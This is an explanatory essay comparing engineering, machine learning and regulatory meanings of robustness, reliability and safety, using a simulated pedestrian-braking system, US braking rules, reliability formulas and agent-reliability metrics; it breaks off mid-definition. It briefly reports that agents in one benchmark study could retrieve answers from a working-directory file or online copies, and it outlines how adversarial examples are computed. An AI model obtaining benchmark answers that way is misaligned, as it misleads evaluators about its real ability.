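# What robustness, reliability and safety mean to engineers, machine learning researchers and regulators

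## Who uses these words, and what does an assurance claim contain?

Engineers, machine learning researchers and regulators all want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be robust, reliable and safe. In ordinary English, a robust thing keeps working when conditions get worse, a reliable thing works every time, and a safe thing does not hurt anybody. Each profession has given these words technical meanings, mostly in documents written for its own readers, and those meanings overlap but are not identical. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) warned that misusing established safety terms can mislead people about what an AI system has achieved and give them "a false sense of safety".

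### Three communities and their documents

Engineers who build cars, aircraft or medical devices write standards and safety cases. A standard sets out what a developer has to do and to show. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a road vehicle, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the vehicle works as designed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor reads it and decides whether it is good enough for the system to go into service. Even a small system can need a long safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The method it follows, from the University of York, requires 34 items of evidence and argument.

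Machine learning researchers write papers, assemble benchmarks (shared test sets with a score) and publish model cards, which describe a model's intended use, test results and limits. Their readers are other researchers, who decide which method to build on, and developers, who decide which model to download. Neither group needs to have a particular car or hospital in mind. Borg and colleagues point out that research on testing machine learning has largely used collections of images with no running system attached. Researchers also belong to several communities. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) compared AI safety, fair machine learning and the study of autonomous machines that work around people, and traced the differences between these fields to "incommensurate interpretations" of labels such as "safety" and "fair".

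Regulators write statutes, binding rules and guidance. In May 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the statute behind the rule requires the transport department to set "minimum performance standards" for crash avoidance. Carmakers use such a rule to find out what they must build, and the agency uses it to decide whether a car complies.

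Guidance has no such force. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019) is a guide to running public-sector AI projects responsibly, written for the civil servants in charge of them. It groups accuracy, reliability, security and robustness under safety. The SMIRK engineers gave reliability high priority and security low priority, because ISO 21448 does not cover deliberate attacks. A civil servant and a car engineer who both ask for "safety" may therefore disagree about whether that includes protection against attackers.

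### From hazard to failure, in one car

SMIRK is software that uses a car's camera and radar to brake when somebody steps into the road. Harm is injury or damage, such as a pedestrian's broken leg or a crumpled car boot after the driver behind fails to stop. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK. The car might fail to detect a pedestrian, or it might brake hard when nobody is there, which they call ghost braking.

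Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The SMIRK team also considered whether the driver could still prevent the harm. Missing a pedestrian is more severe than ghost braking, which is braking when nothing is in the way, but an attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

A requirement is a statement of what the system must do. SMIRK's main one is that the car shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" covers missed pedestrians and the "only if" covers ghost braking. This requirement combines two kinds that Khlaaf would have developers keep separate: those that express what the makers want the system to do, and safety requirements, which developers derive from the harm the system could cause while doing it.

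The model is the trained network, in this case an object detector that draws boxes around people in camera images. The system is the model plus everything around it. In SMIRK, that includes the radar, the brakes, an anomaly detector (a second network that rejects images unlike the training data), and some hand-written rules, such as one that assumes pedestrians are on the ground.

Suppose the training images contained nobody in reflective clothing. That gap is a fault, or defect, and it can lie dormant for years. Then a road worker wearing reflective strips crosses the road, and the software registers no pedestrian. This wrong internal state is an error. The car does not brake although it is required to, and that is a failure. *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) takes this chain from the computer scientist Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues, and adds that it can repeat from one component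 to the next. Someone examining only the detector will call the missed worker a failure, while the engineer responsible for the brake controller will call it an external fault.

Engineers do not agree on what "fault", "error" and "failure" mean. Each branch of computing had its own "lingo" until Jean-Claude Laprie proposed a common model in the early 1990s, according to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), but his model did not replace every rival. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (2016) observes that an "error" in the software engineering glossary of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, corresponds to a "fault" for Laprie and Avižienis. Khlaaf, who follows a later international vocabulary, defines a fault as the manifestation of an error, whereas in Laprie's model a fault causes an error. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the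 World)* (2022) contrasts the chain from fault to error to failure with the usage of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, for whom every failure is a fault but some faults are not failures.

In machine learning, the test distribution is the mix of cases used to test a model. SMIRK's final test set held 208,884 simulated images, and their mix differs from that on real country roads. All the images showed clear daylight, 97% contained a pedestrian, and every pedestrian was a woman in business clothes, a child or a construction worker.

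Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A detector trained only on daylight images, for example, faces distribution shift at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that rates cars, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but make a negligible difference on dark roads. Distribution shift may not be the whole explanation, since a camera also records less in the dark, whatever images were used in training.

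### The five parts of a claim

An assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that an object has a property under stated conditions and to a stated degree, called the threshold. The object, property, conditions and threshold determine what would make the claim true. The evidence gives a reader grounds to believe the claim, but even extensive evidence does not guarantee that it is true, and a poorly supported claim may still be true.

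The sentence "this pedestrian detector is robust" names a property in one word but doesn't specify what has it, since "detector" could mean the network, the network with its anomaly detector, or the function that the car's owner bought. It also gives no conditions, threshold or evidence. Readers will fill these in from the documents they know best, usually without noticing.

An engineer's version can come directly from SMIRK's requirements. The US braking standard is a fair model for a regulator's version, though a regulator would more likely write "complies" than "robust". The standard applies to the vehicle, and its text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, measures distances to a "pedestrian test mannequin". Harris and colleagues summarize the standard as requiring the car to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake automatically for them at speeds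 up to 45 mph. Because compliance refers to set scenarios, a change in their wording can change what a compliant car has to do. An amendment in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) made such a change by correcting an error in the scenario for an obstructed pedestrian crossing the road.

The researcher's version below is a typical one, with an invented threshold of 0.99.

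| Part | Engineer | Researcher | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The detector with its anomaly detector and rules, as part of one braking system | The trained network | The whole vehicle |
| Property | Performs as required whatever the pedestrian's upright pose, size or appearance | Still finds pedestrians of kinds absent from the training data | Does not touch the mannequin |
| Conditions | Clear daylight, rural road, at most one pedestrian, speeds up to 70 km/h | A set of images kept back from training | Set test scenarios, in daylight and darkness |
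| Threshold | Within 80 m, at least 93% found and false positives in at most 0.1% of images; within 50 m, at most 7% missed | Average precision of at least 0.99 | No contact |
| Evidence | A safety case with independent tests | A score in a paper | Track tests of the vehicle |

### One detector, different verdicts

SMIRK's published results make it possible to check these versions against one another. Average precision, the researcher's measure, runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (the share of the detector's boxes that really mark a pedestrian) with recall (the share of pedestrians that get a box) across all the confidence settings of the detector. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box well enough, and the usual measure of overlap is intersection over union:

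IoU = (area that both boxes share) / (total area that the two boxes cover)

Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5. The network alone scored 0.994 on the final test images, whose pedestrian types were all absent from the training data, so the researcher's claim is true.

The engineer's claim about the same network is false. Within 80 metres, the network produced 330 false positives in 158,066 images, or 0.21%, about twice the permitted 0.1%. Adding the anomaly detector cut the rate to 0.015%, and the combination met every requirement. However, the share of pedestrians missed within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still within the 7% limit, and average precision fell to 0.988, below the researcher's bar of 0.99, which the network alone had cleared. That bar is invented, but the detector did lower average precision while reducing false positives, so a developer who chose the version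 with the better benchmark score would have chosen the one that fails the safety case.

Even "false positive" means something different for the network than for the car. About half of the network's 330 false positives were pyramids that it mistook for people. The rest were children it had detected, but with a box that overlapped too little with the true one. A researcher scoring boxes would count all of these as mistakes, but the car should brake for a badly boxed child, and Borg and colleagues do not count that as ghost braking.

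The result differs again under the regulator's criterion of no contact. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always started to brake at the first possible moment, as its main requirement specifies, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one of the two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had lost almost none of its initial speed of 16 metres per second when it struck. These scenarios were not from the US standard, so they do not show that a car with SMIRK would fail it. SMIRK's designers excluded darkness from the operating conditions, and their evidence does not bear on it. The same goes for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model go wrong. Many researchers would think of these first on reading the word "robust".

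Cars on sale show the same dependence on conditions that appeared in simulation. IIHS had given the Honda CR-V an "advanced" grade, the second highest after "superior", in its night-time rating, which uses dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS researchers then drove a 2023 CR-V at a dummy at 25 mph and varied its clothing and the lighting of the crossing. The car hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. With low beams on an unlit road, it also did not slow for a dummy in black, but with high beams it slowed by 40%. A Subaru Forester, which had a "superior" grade, avoided the dummy in all but one run. A buyer who took the Honda's grade to mean that the car stops for people at night would have been badly wrong, although the same reading of the Subaru's grade would have been nearly right.

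The regulator's standard is hard to meet. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that current systems have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. A maker of such a car could truthfully say that its pedestrian detector performs well in daylight at town speeds, but an official who took this to mean that the car meets the federal standard would be wrong.

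That example is hypothetical, and nothing in the SMIRK results shows that anyone was misled. "Robust" is ambiguous, so a sentence containing it may be misread, but showing that it was misread requires an actual reader who understood the claim in the wrong sense. The test for a shift in sense is narrower and easier to apply. A claim has changed meaning when a reader fills in the object, property, conditions, threshold or evidence differently from its author.

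## What does reliability mean?

Engineers call an item reliable if it can do what is required of it for a stated length of time, in stated conditions, without failing. This definition follows *reliability of an item* (2023), an entry in a vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic equipment. Anyone who claims reliability in this sense has to name the item, the requirement, the conditions and the length of time. Statisticians, machine learning researchers and government departments use the same word, often with no length of time in mind.

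### Surviving for a stated time

IEC allows the time to be measured in operating cycles or distance run as well as clock time, provided the writer states the unit. The conditions include stress and maintenance. A second entry, IEC's *reliability* (2015), expresses the ability as the probability R(t) that the item performs as required from time 0 to time t, usually assuming that it works at time 0.

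In *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, Adams says a complete reliability statement must give a probability, an intended function, a time and a set of conditions. One of his examples is an aircraft navigation unit with a 0.9991 probability of operating as specified for the next 10 hours in flight. Adams says this kind of number is an estimate and should come with a confidence interval.

The simplest formula for R(t) assumes a constant failure rate, λ. An item that still works then has the same chance of failing in the next hour however old it is, so the surviving share of a large batch shrinks by the same fraction every hour:

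R(t) = exp(−λt)

With λ = 0.00001 failures per hour and t = 1,000 hours, R = exp(−0.01) = 0.99. Out of 1,000 such items, about ten fail in that time. The mean time to failure is 1/λ, which here is 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. Almost two thirds of the items fail before then, since R(100,000) = exp(−1) = 0.37.

Two products with the same average lifetime can also differ in reliability. Adams compares two manufacturers whose products both last 100 hours on average. For a 10-hour mission, the product with a constant failure rate has a reliability of 0.905, while the other, whose lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 hours, has a reliability of 0.988. For missions longer than about 120 hours, the product with the constant failure rate is more reliable.

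A constant failure rate suits hardware whose early defects have already shown up and whose wear does not yet matter. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends it for this period, which is the long flat part of the "bathtub" curve. Worn parts fail at a rising rate and need a different formula, although nobody can predict exactly when they will fail either.

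### Failures that come from the design

Safety engineers divide failures into random and systematic ones. By the standard definitions, a random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, called these definitions "more than a little mystifying" and raised the case of stray photons that flip a bit in memory.

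Software does not degrade, so its failures are systematic, which undermines some of the most useful calculations in reliability engineering. Suppose a brake controller has a 1% chance of a random hardware failure over 1,000 hours. If two controllers fail independently, the chance that both fail in that time is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. A second copy of the same software gives no such benefit. For example, a second copy of SMIRK's detector, given the same camera image, would mistake the same pyramids for people. Reinstalling the program also brings back the flaw, whereas replacing a worn relay with a new one of the same type fixes the fault.

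Khlaaf concludes that measuring the safety of software through random failures is "technically infeasible" and does not help find the design problems that cause the failures. She says the same objection applies to machine learning models, whose scale and complexity make hardware techniques even less suitable.

Some specialists in software reliability reject the first half of that conclusion. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the distinction between random and systematic failures "very misleading". *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, another contribution to a system safety mailing list, explains why. A program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur, but nobody knows when they will, because the inputs come from an uncertain world. The sequence of successes and failures is therefore random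 even though the program is deterministic.

On this view, engineers can treat each use of the software as a trial with a fixed probability p of failure. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that an annex to IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, uses this approach, and that it has worked for assessing protection systems at British nuclear power stations. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To show with 99% confidence that p is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 4,600 representative trials without a failure. This kind of testing soon becomes impractical for stricter targets. Flight-control systems in civil aircraft have a target of one failure in a billion hours, and showing with the same confidence that a system meets it would take more than 500,000 years of failure-free testing.

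The two sides are partly answering different questions. Khlaaf is right that a probability does not identify which line of code or which gap in the training data to fix, but it is still meaningful because operators can use it to judge how often to expect failures. The probability depends on the mix of inputs, which engineers call the operational profile, so an estimate made for one mix does not carry over to another.

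Machine learning researchers have borrowed from reliability engineering. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, took three principles from it: prevent failures, identify them when they occur, and fix them. They preferred the term "reliability" because they thought "robustness" was too narrow to cover, for instance, the misuse of a badly documented model.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, went further and put a number on the reliability of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input. In outline, they divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up, over all the cells:

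(chance that the next input falls in the cell) × (chance that the model misclassifies an input from the cell)

The operational profile supplies the first factor. Tests of the model on slightly changed inputs help to supply the second. Suppose a detector misclassifies 0.1% of inputs by day and 5% at night. Its overall misclassification rate is 0.59% for a driver who does 10% of her driving at night and 2.55% for one who does half of it at night. The same detector is less reliable for the second driver, misclassifying inputs more than four times as often.

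Dong and colleagues use "reliability" and "safety" interchangeably in part of their paper. They explain in a footnote that they take a reliability claim to concern the probability of failures, and a safety claim to concern failures that are relevant to safety. The two "do not require different statistical reasoning", so either word can describe the probability of a safety-relevant failure. This is correct as a point about statistics, but it holds only after somebody has decided which failures are relevant to safety, and it leaves out harm done by a system that works exactly as specified. A reader who sees "safety" in one of their probability statements without having read the footnote could easily miss both restrictions.

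### Getting the same reading twice

In psychology and the social sciences, reliability is a property of a measurement. Classical test theory, the standard account of exam and questionnaire scores, treats each score as a true value plus random error, and defines

reliability = (variance of the true values) / (variance of the observed scores)

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. A test can be reliable without measuring the right thing. For example, bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high are perfectly reliable in this sense.

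Machine learning has this kind of reliability wherever people label data. Imagine two annotators who each read 100 chatbot answers and mark 90 as harmless and 10 as harmful. They agree on 90 of the answers, which sounds good. But if each had handed out the same number of labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

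kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Dataset makers who call their labels reliable usually mean a figure like this. It describes only the labelling, and a model trained on the labels may still fail constantly.

### Confidence that matches the results

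In weather forecasting, a forecaster is reliable if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Machine learning researchers call this property calibration, but the chart they use to check it is still called a "reliability diagram". To draw one, they group predictions by stated confidence and plot the share that were correct in each group. For a perfectly calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal.

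Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, illustrate the danger of poor calibration with a hypothetical AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running searches or editing files). The agent checks proposed changes to a program for bugs, and a software team blocks any change that it flags with more than 85% confidence. A month later, the team finds that warnings given with 90% confidence were right only 55% of the time, so the policy has blocked dozens of good changes.

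The expected calibration error is the usual summary of a reliability diagram. It averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Suppose 40% of the agent's warnings came with 90% confidence and were right 55% of the time, and the other 60% came with 60% confidence and were right 60% of the time. Then the error is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.14. That may look tolerable even though all of it comes from the 90% confidence warnings, which are the ones the team acts on.

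Confidence scores can also be well calibrated but useless. If the agent attaches 70% confidence to every warning and 70% of them are right, the calibration error is zero, but the team can't use the scores to tell correct warnings from false ones. For that, the agent also needs discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to its correct answers than to its mistakes.

### Succeeding every time

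People who repeatedly give an AI agent the same kind of job usually want it to succeed every time. The metric pass^k measures this as the probability that k independent tries at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks in a benchmark. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every try, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. The same agent's pass@8 is 0.99999999.

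Of the meanings of reliability outside engineering, pass^k, the probability that all k tries succeed, is closest to R(t), the probability of running for t hours without failure. If the chance of failure per try is constant, pass^k decays exponentially with the number of tries, just as R(t) decays exponentially with time when the failure rate is constant.

An average success rate does not determine pass^k. A second agent might always succeed on 90% of the tasks and always fail on the other 10%. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 0.90. The two agents are indistinguishable on a benchmark that runs each task once.

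### Twelve metrics for agents

Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure these differences. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding and combining information from the web. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

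Each agent did every task five times. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in their output, to zero where possible. They then reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how badly.

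From these runs they computed twelve metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each metric is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The ranges below come from the leaderboard on the study's companion site, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Metric | What scores highly | Lowest and highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | The same result on every run of a task | 0.55 to 0.87 |
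| Consistency | Action mix | The same types of action on every run | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Consistency | Action order | The same sequence of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Similar cost and time on every run | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when formats change | 0.82 to 1.00 |
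| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy holds up when instructions are reworded | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence matches the success rate | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Small squared gap between confidence and result | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | No rule violations | 0.67 to 0.99 |
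| Safety | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they happen | 0.39 to 0.88 |

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic failures by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Outcome consistency has the simplest formula. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the metric is the average over all tasks. Five successes out of five give (2 − 1)² = 1, four out of five give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three out of five give 0.04. An agent that never succeeds has p = 0 and gets a perfect score of (0 − 1)² = 1, but its reliability in the engineering sense is zero because it never performs as required. If it also reported zero confidence every time, it would get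 a perfect Brier score. Its robustness scores would be undefined, because they divide by the accuracy under normal conditions, which is zero.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this consequence deliberately. They want to know whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which accuracy does not reveal. Two agents might each succeed 60% of the time. If one always succeeds on the same tasks, its developers can identify the others and either repair the agent or avoid using it for them. If the other has a 60% chance of success on every task, there is no such set of tasks to identify. Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability alone would guarantee reliability only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. They also concede that consistency is not always desirable, for example in a brainstorming tool that is meant to produce varied ideas.

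Outcome consistency is less independent of accuracy than they suggest. Whatever the mix of tasks, the average of (2p − 1)² cannot be lower than the value for the agent's average success rate. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time can score anything from 0 to 1, but one that succeeds 16.7% of the time cannot score below 0.44. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard has that success rate, and its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of every other agent except the four most accurate. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent with an accuracy of 50.3%, and some of the gap between these two scores follows from the formula.

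This formula corrects an earlier one that still appears in Princeton University's *Methodology*. The earlier formula gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all agree, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Outcome-consistency figures from the preprint are therefore not comparable with the current ones, although both have the same name.

Overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small gains in reliability, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. For example, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795, while its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829 for the newer model. Compliance with the rules fell slightly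 between the two models, from 0.949 to 0.936.

The conclusion holds better for some metrics than for others. Most agents score near the top for coping with faults and changed formats, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Many handle a broken tool well but do worse when a user rewords the request. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, but on τ-bench the reliability diagrams still show severe overconfidence. Consistency shows the least progress, and smaller models often match or beat larger ones on it. Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

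The study has limits, and the paper lists most of them. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers ran each with only one scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy. The safety scores depend on the judgement of a single model, GPT-4o, which raises the question of reliability in the psychologist's sense, namely whether GPT-4o, or a human, would give the same verdict twice. While auditing the GAIA runs, the team also found that agents could get the answers from a file in their working directory or from copies of the benchmark online, and closed those routes before publishing the final results. The study does not cover models released since mid-2026.

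Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics a "working operationalization" of reliability, something to measure while researchers develop the theory. They do not present their scores as engineering reliability, which would require an agreed notion of failure, a known operational profile and fixed operating conditions. They argue that AI agents have none of these yet. An agent may reach the right answer by an unsafe route, and it may encounter web pages and requests that no designer listed. After reading reviewers' comments, they considered a title that would emphasize measurement over definition, but they kept the old one because other researchers were already citing it.

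### What policy texts ask for

Policy writers use "reliable" more loosely. In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is "reliable". It commits the department to giving its AI "explicit, well-defined uses" and to testing the AI's safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life cycle. An engineer would recognize the defined uses as conditions and approve of the continued testing. But the principle gives no failure rate or threshold, and it includes safety and security under reliability.

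The European Commission's expert group on AI defined reliability differently in its 2019 ethics guidelines, where a reliable system is one that works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. Many machine learning researchers would call that robustness. NIST's framework for managing AI risk uses a definition close to the engineers' one.

None of these texts specifies which measurement a supplier should provide, and accuracy is the most readily available. In comments to NIST on a draft about benchmarks, researchers at Princeton University wrote that evaluations today focus almost exclusively on accuracy. A benchmark score of 90% is not enough for a supplier to prove reliability to a buyer, because an agent with that score could have either a 43% or a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

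## What does robustness mean?

A thing is robust if some property of it holds up when something else changes. Statisticians, software engineers and machine learning researchers all use the word this way, but they have different properties and changes in mind. The European Union's AI Act also uses the word, but its robustness requirement does not cover the deliberate attacks that many machine learning researchers think of first.

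### Robust statistics and robust software

The statistician George Box introduced the word "robustness" to his field in 1953. Many statistical tests assume that the data follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, but real data seldom follow it exactly. Box found that tests which compare the averages of several groups still work well when the assumption is wrong, but tests which compare how spread out the groups are can give badly wrong results. Statisticians often ran a test of spread first, to check that it was safe to compare the averages. Box objected that this first test was the more fragile of the two, and compared it to sending out a rowing boat to see whether an ocean liner could safely leave harbour.

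Box gave a more precise definition in 1955, quoted in MacTutor's online biography *George Edward Pelham Box*. A statistical criterion should respond to the factors it is meant to test, but not to changes in other factors "of a magnitude likely to occur in practice". Meeting the second requirement makes it robust. Box's robustness was therefore limited from the beginning to realistic changes in irrelevant factors, and a test that never responded to anything would fail the first requirement.

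A very small amount of bad data can matter. If readings follow a bell curve, the standard deviation measures their spread about 12% more efficiently than the mean absolute deviation, which averages the distances from the centre without squaring them. John Tukey showed in 1960 that this advantage disappears if only two readings in every thousand come from a curve three times as wide. Peter Huber then built a general theory, in which the data come from a mixture:

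F = (1 − ε)G + εH

Here G is the distribution that the statistician assumed, H is some other distribution, and ε is the share of the data that comes from H. Huber looked for the estimator that performs best under the worst possible H. The median can be less affected by bad data than the mean. If nine thermometers read 20 degrees and a broken one reads 1,000, the mean is 118, but the median is still 20.

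Software engineers call a program robust if it works correctly when it receives invalid inputs or runs under stress. A hotel's booking site that receives the date 31 February should reject it with a message, not crash or book a room for 3 March. In statistics, a robust answer hardly changes when the data change, but robust software should respond quite differently to a bad input than to a good one. SMIRK's anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike the training data, contributes to robustness in the software engineer's sense. Some newer documents combine several senses. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that one international standard lists invalid data as a threat to robustness alongside unseen, biased and adversarial data.

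### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good image classifier to be robust to small perturbations, since a small change to a picture does not change what it shows. They found that the classifiers of the day were not. For an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f give that label:

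minimize ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l

Every pixel value in x + r also had to stay between 0 and 1. The length ‖r‖₂, called the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The exact answer is generally too hard to compute for a neural network, so they used an optimizer that approximates it. It produced a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, a leading image classifier, labelled every picture in one altered set as an ostrich.

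Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. One of their small networks for reading handwritten digits made no errors on its training images with added random noise of standard deviation 0.1. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made it misread every digit. Digits altered to fool one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

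Researchers usually define robustness to such changes as a worst case:

adversarial robustness = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ b )

In this formula, y is the right label and b is a small limit on the size of the attacker's change, δ. If a single δ within that limit produces a wrong label, the image counts as a failure, however rare that δ would be in nature. More than a decade of work on attacks and defences has not solved the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is about convolutional networks, which developers have long used for images.

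Adversarial robustness became such a popular subject that many researchers began to call it just "robustness", as Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Others, such as researchers in speech recognition, did not adopt this usage. They were more concerned with street noise, wind and background chatter, which their systems encounter all the time.

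### Fog, blur and new hospitals

Nobody designs fog to fool a classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark for ordinary changes of this kind. They took test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, motion blur, snow, fog and changes in brightness. They define robustness to them as an average:

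corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

The benchmark's overall score weights all 15 types of corruption equally, though ideally it would weight each by how often it occurs in the world.

They also define perturbation robustness as the chance that a network gives a slightly altered image the same label it gives the original, P( f(ε(x)) = f(x) ), averaged over the alterations ε. The formula doesn't include the correct label y, so a network that labels every picture "toucan" has perfect perturbation robustness.

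Even within one of these senses, whether robustness has improved can depend on how it is scored. ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, made fewer mistakes on corrupted images, scoring 77 on a scale where AlexNet's errors count as 100. It also made fewer mistakes on clean images, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much corruption added to the error rate, they found negligible progress from AlexNet to the ResNet networks. A developer and a critic could therefore cite the same study for opposite conclusions about whether image classifiers had become more robust.

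A change of hospital, country or year is harder to write down as a corruption of a known image. Researchers describe it as a shift from the distribution D that supplied the training data to another distribution D′, and they measure

accuracy under shift = P( f(x) = y ) when (x, y) comes from D′

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that may cause such a shift by upgrading its X-ray machine. Hornischer (2026) describes a model that has learned to predict "cow" from grass. It does well on pictures like those in its training data but fails on others.

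Researchers often compare a model's accuracy under D′ with its accuracy under D, and call the model more robust if the drop is smaller. By this measure, a model can count as more robust because its accuracy under D was already low. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 58% has a smaller drop than one that goes from 95% to 90%, but almost any user would prefer the second.

A model can be robust in one of these senses but not another. Attackers had already learned to bypass Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial examples, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it still made a network's answers much steadier under everyday perturbations. Conversely, a network that withstands every tiny change to a picture of a cow in a field may still fail to recognize a cow on a beach, because the two pictures differ by far more than the attacker is allowed to change.

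### Robustness of what, and to what?

"Robust" is incomplete in the way that "taller" is incomplete. Nobody can check whether Anna is taller without knowing whom she is taller than. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and follow the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote in treating robustness as a relation with four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the lighting. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. If T is the target under normal conditions and T_m is the target once the modifier has the value m, the relation is

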